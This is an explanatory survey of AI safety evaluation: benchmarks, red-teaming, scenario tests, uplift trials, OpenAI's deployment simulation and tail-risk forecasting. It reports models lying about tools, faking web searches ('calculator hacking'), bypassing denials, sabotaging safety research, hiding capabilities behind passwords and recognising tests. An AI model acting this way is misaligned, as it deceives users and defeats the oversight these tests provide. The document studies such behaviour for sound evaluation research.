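The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of a test result under the higher of two possible harm rates, divided by its probability under the lower one. A value near 1 means that the result barely helps to distinguish the two rates. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose that both rates are equally likely before the test and that the model gives no harmful responses. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ ≈ 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ ≈ 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

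Under the formula, a test that finds a harmful answer can still be evidence for the lower of two rates of harm. At a rate of 1%, the 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, and at 0.5%, about three, so finding exactly one is evidence for the lower rate.

Testing without a failure provides little evidence that a rare harm is rare enough. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. These calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. A benchmark with 50 rewordings of one request about bombs provides much less evidence than 50 independent prompts would.

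A skilled red team can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if a dangerous model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. But if the team breaks dangerous and safe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence. This is a good reason to distrust an "attack success rate" reported without the same attack's success rate against a safe model.

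Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and real evaluators rarely know the percentages for their own tests. This also supports Barnett and Thiergart's point about upper bounds. The original test of GPT-4 Turbo detected the model's abilities poorly, but nobody could have known how poorly until Naptime did better.

Researchers can test whether evaluators are able to recover a hidden capability by hiding one on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. This is encouraging, but a capability that researchers hid with a password may be easier to recover than one that is hidden for other reasons.

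### Scenario tests of propensity

In a scenario test, evaluators put a model in a situation and observe what it does, whereas a red team tries to make it misbehave. The evaluators build a mock workplace, give an agent an ordinary task and include an obstacle or a temptation, such as a file it lacks permission to change. They run the scenario many times because the same model may act differently each time, and a grader reads the record of each run.

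OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI often creates these tests after identifying a failure and repeats them on later models, so they are better at detecting the return of a known problem than at finding a new one. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, addresses a more distant risk. It simulates a model's work on safety research inside an AI company, where misbehaviour could make later models less safe and be hard to detect.

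Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 6 of 200 test runs, a rate of 3% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. The rate after release may differ. If every test run contains a forbidden file but only one real task in 50 does, the rate would be closer to 0.06% of real tasks. This estimate assumes that the test files resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

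Passing every scenario doesn't prove that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart make this argument about "honeypots", scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to do harm without detection. Bad behaviour in a honeypot is evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Kaur's reasoning applies here too, so passing a scenario that often catches badly behaved models does provide some reassurance.

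These tests can cause harm if the model can reach systems outside the mock workplace. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, suspended many tests in which a model can access the internet. The company now monitors tests that require web search as they run.

### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures a change in people. Researchers have used the design to test whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology, and similar experiments to test whether they change political opinions. The quantity of interest is usually the average treatment effect:

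ATE = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without an AI system. But if chance decides who gets the system, the two groups should be alike on average before the trial begins, and the difference between their average outcomes afterwards is an estimate of the system's average effect.

An average treatment effect can hide differences between people. If a chatbot makes a tenth of its users lonelier and another tenth less lonely by the same amount, the average effect is zero. Researchers can look for effects in particular groups, such as people who were already lonely, but each group is smaller than the whole trial, so the estimates are less precise.

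Precision depends largely on the number of participants. Suppose 5% of people suffer some harm without the AI system and researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. They will usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

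where p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10, and the figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The answer is about 430 people per group.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more people, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 people per group. Testing the invented companion-app prediction, of two extra cases of emotional dependence per hundred users, would take about 2,200 per group if 5% became dependent on the comparison version. Some participants will drop out over six months, so the researchers would have to recruit more than that.

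*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard for new causal claims, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. Under this standard, the trial would need about 730 people per group instead of 430. The stricter standard makes sense for a surprising finding that might change policy, but it is less clearly right for an early warning of harm, because missing a harm may be worse than raising a false alarm. With 430 people per group, a trial held to the stricter standard would miss the rise from 5% to 10% about half the time.

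### What goes wrong in AI trials

In a trial of AI, the model may change during the study and the control group may be able to use it, whereas drug trials can usually assume that the drug stays the same and that the control group cannot get it. Paskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift trials in fields such as biosecurity and education. The practitioners said that models were changing rapidly and that participants' everyday tools were changing too.

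Researchers can deal with updates by using the same version of the model throughout a trial, but by the time the results appear, nobody may be using that version. A short trial avoids this problem but cannot detect slow harms, and there is no good way to resolve this conflict. Researchers can at least record the exact version, instructions and settings so that others can judge whether a later system is similar.

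Control participants who use AI anyway can greatly reduce a trial's power to detect harm. In the example above, suppose 30% of the control group use the chatbot and suffer its full effect. The control group's rate of harm rises from 5% to 6.5%, so the difference between the groups shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.5. With 430 people per group, power falls from 80% to about 46%, and restoring it would take about 970 people per group.

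Excluding control participants who cheated by using AI would undo the random assignment, because people who cheat may be more anxious, more ambitious or better with computers than those who don't. It is safer to keep all participants in their assigned groups and record which tools each one used. Comparing the groups this way measures the effect of offering AI access, which is smaller than the effect of using it.

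People in a trial can also affect each other. If half a school class has a chatbot, the chatbot's answers will soon reach the other half. Researchers can assign whole classes instead of individual pupils, but then 30 pupils in one class provide less information than 30 unconnected people, so the trial has to be larger.

The task may also be too narrow. A trial might ask people to write one memo in 20 minutes and find that those with AI get higher marks. According to the guidelines, AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or sheer length. Writing may also be the part of the job that AI makes easiest, while the hard part is deciding what the memo should recommend.

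### A trial of medical advice

A trial published in 2026 shows how much test results for a model can differ from results for people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

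The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to use one of three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version of the experiment in which a language model played the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
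|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47.0% | No significant difference from people using the models |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, but people using them did so less often than people who mostly searched the web. For these models and tasks, the uplift was therefore zero or negative.

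The conversations help explain why. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of them, compared with 94.9% when tested alone, partly because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models usually offered more than one possibility, and a layperson had little basis for choosing between them.

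The models were also sensitive to wording. Two participants described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Most of this problem did not appear in tests with simulated patients. A language model playing a patient tends to state the details in its instructions clearly and follow the suggestions it receives. Real people forget things, don't know which symptoms matter and misread the reply. The simulated patients also varied less than the real ones, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

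Anthropic has proposed having models play users. Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot gives bad replies after several turns, but they are much less reliable for estimating what will happen to real people. Anthropic asks evaluators to be honest about how simulation compares with real behaviour.

The trial also has limits. Its participants only read about an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the size of the gap could well have changed. Another benchmark of medical knowledge would not show whether it had.

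### Experiments inside live products

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by randomising what people get from a product they already use. The largest such experiments on political harm concern social media feeds, where machine-learning systems choose the order of posts. Critics had long predicted that these systems would polarise their users.

In 2020 a group of academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test this during the US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported one of the experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). The experiment included more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months, some of them had their ranked feed replaced with one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political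 and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not change detectably.

Many people took this to mean that the algorithm was harmless, or even that it protected users from misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Around the election, Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feed, so the experiment compared a newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

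The original team stood by its results and replied that it had warned in its paper that findings might differ at another time or under other conditions. Random assignment still gave a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were in those months, so the study remains internally valid. Its external validity is weaker, because Meta's ordinary algorithm might have done less well against the other feed. Users of a live product can seldom tell when the company changes it, and outside researchers may not find out until later.

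The experiment also tested only what happens when people lose the algorithm, and a later study suggests that gaining it has a different effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched the other way did not move in the opposite direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A null result from removing an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that introducing it had no effect.

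Neither switch changed how users felt about the opposing party, but another experiment did so by targeting particular posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, the extension moved these posts up or down the feed. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

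The extension let the researchers work without X's permission and change one part of the feed instead of replacing the whole ranking. But ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts. Everyone else on X still had the ordinary feed, so politicians and activists had no reason to change what they posted. They might write fewer hostile posts, or learn to word them so that the model missed them, if X demoted such posts for all its users.

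## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

Tests before release can often predict, to within a factor of two, how frequently a chatbot will misbehave in ordinary use. But researchers using the best-documented method could not show that it predicts better than simply assuming the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

Benchmarks and red-teaming are poorly suited to predicting how often a behaviour will occur after release, because evaluators pick prompts for being difficult or dangerous. To forecast that rate, a developer needs prompts in the proportions that users send them, and the obvious source is the previous model's traffic.

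### Replaying old conversations

A deployment simulation uses replayed traffic to forecast how a model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
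2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

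If a user has sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a tax return, for example, GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's answers, and writes the next answer, which the user never sees. Because GPT-5.4 writes only one answer, the method misses anything that builds up over several of its own replies. Williams and colleagues simulated longer exchanges in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

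The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers removed identifying details and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, coding agents and chats with attached files, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models.

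The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

These rates measure how often a grader, here another OpenAI model, flagged a behaviour in the model's replies, not how often people were injured. For replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, the simulation forecast a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and the grader later found 5.2, but neither number measures how many people became ill. Using the same grader before and after release also makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If the grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000, those false alarms are added to both rates and bring their ratio closer to one.

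### A correlation of 0.91

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with real rates for three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They based each forecast on the previous model's conversations. Across the 60 pairs of rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be off by enough to give 15 or about 7.

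The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are far more common than others regardless of the model. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than 5. Any forecast that gives high rates to the common behaviours and low rates to the rare ones will correlate well with the observed rates. The simulation's correlation, calculated from the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues publish, is about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives about 0.87.

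| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Better or worse than the last model?

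A developer may care less about the exact rate of a problem than about whether it is growing. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across categories of disallowed content, they found 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

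The comparison covers only 13 changes, and 4 of them involve GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where the test could not detect any change because no model gave a bad answer to its prompts. Without that category, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Across all categories, with small changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

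The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, and it doesn't need a new set of prompts for each kind of misbehaviour. But the evidence for a gap as wide as 92% versus 54% is weak.

### The "no change" forecast

A "no change" forecast uses the previous model's real rate as the prediction for the new model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the claim that their simulation would beat it, meaning that they put the claim and the planned analysis on record in advance. To score each forecast they used

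score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower is better. The formula punishes a forecast most for giving a very low rate to something that turns out to be common.

The data did not support the claim. The simulation scored better than the other method in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

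That does not show that the simulation is worse. The average depends mostly on a few common categories of behaviour, and fabricated facts lowered the simulation's score more than any other category. The test could therefore easily have missed a real advantage.

The researchers filed their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been released by then, so the second set was not a true pre-release forecast, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

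After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting this typing error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The other mistake had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The simulation still beat the corrected forecasts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all this. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions that the simulation failed to beat "no change" overall.

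Williams and colleagues defend the method by pointing to the categories whose rates changed most. The simulation's prediction was closer than a prediction of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less.

This comparison favours the simulation because it covers only categories where the rate changed a lot, so a forecast of "no change" was bound to be wrong. Nobody can pick out those categories before release, but a developer can look for categories where the simulation forecasts a large change. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, eight forecasts differ from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those categories. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose.

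Still, a developer who relies on a "no change" forecast will not foresee any increase in bad behaviour. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.4 would do so in 198, and the actual figure was 207, about three times the old rate.

### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

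In ten million replies, the forecast rate would produce 170 cases and the real rate 3,520. A forecast of no change would have given 1,100, still too low but much closer. A developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when it had tripled.

Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The forecast used a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. At the real rate, that sample should have contained about 70 cases of calculator hacking, but the forecast corresponds to about 3.

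The simulation was also wrong, though by less, about a category closer to real harm than sham web searches, which rarely hurt anyone. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance slightly less often than GPT-5.2, but the rate rose about two and a half times.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step three. When the researchers retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit identified the behaviour, so they would have found it before any user encountered it. Calculator hacking was the only important new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so the audit succeeded in the one case available.

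For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that real traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and an audit of that traffic found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and fewer than 10 times in only 0.5% of such samples. This reasoning assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears ten or more times. So far the only evidence for that is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

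### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from its own real conversations. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old openings / replay on new openings) × (replay on new openings / real rate)

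In the first ratio, only the conversations differ, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any difference must come from the replay environment, such as a search tool that behaves differently from the one in ChatGPT. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

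This is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can foresee what its users will do. But in the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the error from changed traffic was small partly because people seem to have used GPT-5.4 much as they used GPT-5.2. They warn against assuming that the method would work for a model that can do something quite new, since old conversations contain few requests for things the old model could not do.

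Traffic shifts even without a new model. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. This suggests developers should replay only the most recent conversations. The evidence is unclear, though, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

### Replaying the work of agents

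An agent's tasks are harder to replay than a chatbot's conversations. Suppose an agent edited a company's code and then queried a database. To replay the task with a new model, the developer needs the code and the database as they were at the time. Running an untested model on the live versions could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to an agent. The simulating model had access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that date, a collection of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to identify the real one. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the third model chose the simulated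 ending 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the third model did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

A test's ability to fool another model shows how realistic it is, but not how well it predicts behaviour after release. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks provided better evidence of predictive accuracy, because it gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5's use inside OpenAI, but did not report how accurate they were.

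*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests AI customer-service agents in simulated conversations where some tools return invented data. The tests caught faults such as failed tool calls, but the bank still bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation, replaying recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious misalignment flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This result is a forecast, and it tests the method only when someone compares it with Astra's behaviour in use.

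### Can outsiders do the same?

All the real-world rates in this research come from OpenAI, which holds the conversations, runs the graders and chooses what to publish.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether public conversations can predict how often models misbehave in real use. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour in 19 categories with the same models' rates in real use.

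The forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still informative. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. In Williams and colleagues' own comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests using WildChat detected GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the model that wrote the original replies did not show this behaviour.

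WildChat did much worse in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked most closely to agents, which include lying about tools and misreporting completed work. The average error there was about 37 times as large as in the other categories, though a few very large errors probably account for much of that average, since nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat did worse in these categories because its conversations contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which agents go wrong. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

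Outside auditors usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error across the misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader that reads only the confident answer has trouble spotting hidden doubts.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour in replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit for serious misalignment, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether the WildChat results reflect something that also predicts serious failures, or whether Petri's overall scores mostly reflect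 ordinary faults, such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. A second grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Replay cannot measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about ten times in a hundred million.

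*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast failures that testers have never seen. It relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour, here 1 in 10,000. It shows how close each prompt came to succeeding, even when the test recorded only refusals.

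Small probabilities add up over many prompts: if 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Prompts differ a great deal, however, and most of the danger often lies in the few with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the highest ones will go as the number of prompts grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

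ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To find the score that about one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to this theory, the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives the straight line.

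Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. (These numbers are invented.) The exponent halves when the prompts are ten times rarer. If that pattern holds, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹. So even if the test produced no failures, we would forecast that at least one of 100,000 prompts will elicit the behaviour about one time in ten.

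Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how a model would respond to requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 prompts, made forecasts from a small subset and checked them against a larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close and 34% were too low, which is the worse mistake for safety. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

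Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

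### Later tests of the tail forecasts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model would give any harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average gives the estimate for the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

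A test that asks a model each question only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the question is repeated. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request mattered just as much. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, and one rewording raised it to 28%.

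Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst risk among requests they had held back, but the test was easy. They pooled 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, then randomly put 30% in the test set and 70% in the set to forecast. The set to forecast was little more than twice the size of the test set, and nearly every rewording in it had another version of the same request in the test set. Their method also needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates rare behaviour without that access, but for overlong and repetitive answers, which are easier to measure than harmful ones.

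Jones and colleagues' method did badly on a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

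Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line can fail in two ways. The tail may curve, so that the worst scores climb faster than a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that real users send. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no better way of fitting it would help if those prompts carry little information about the attacks. Jones and colleagues may have had better results because they generated all the prompts for each substance in the same way.

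Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained small models so that the riskiest prompts in a large set fell close to the line fitted to a small set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, a model could learn to do well on the risk score without becoming safer. The score depended only on the first word of a reply, so a model might have leaked the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger trained models and found no leaks, while the model without this training had leaked the password in 388.

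## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Some models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, and the change can be for better or worse. When two OpenAI researchers compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work, all six did worse in the test. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

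Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not this changes its behaviour. A model may be able to tell a test from real use without mentioning this in the reasoning it writes before answering. It may also mention the test and then act as it would have otherwise. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a model recognises a test, whether it mentions the test in its reasoning, and whether its behaviour changes.

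### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each was a test. Half were chats and half were agents' tasks, and each half had equal numbers of tests and real uses. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and human reviewers scored 0.81. On agents' tasks, Gemini scored 0.95 and the humans 0.996, which suggests that the agent tests of the time were easy to recognize. All the models classified too many transcripts as tests.

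Williams and colleagues made a similar check on GPT-5.2 in their work on deployment simulation. They gave a fresh copy of the model the full record of a conversation and asked whether the conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also ran two automated monitors over the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the conversation. One searched for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other searched for any reasoning about how the model was being graded or overseen, which OpenAI's researchers call metagaming.

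| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
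| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

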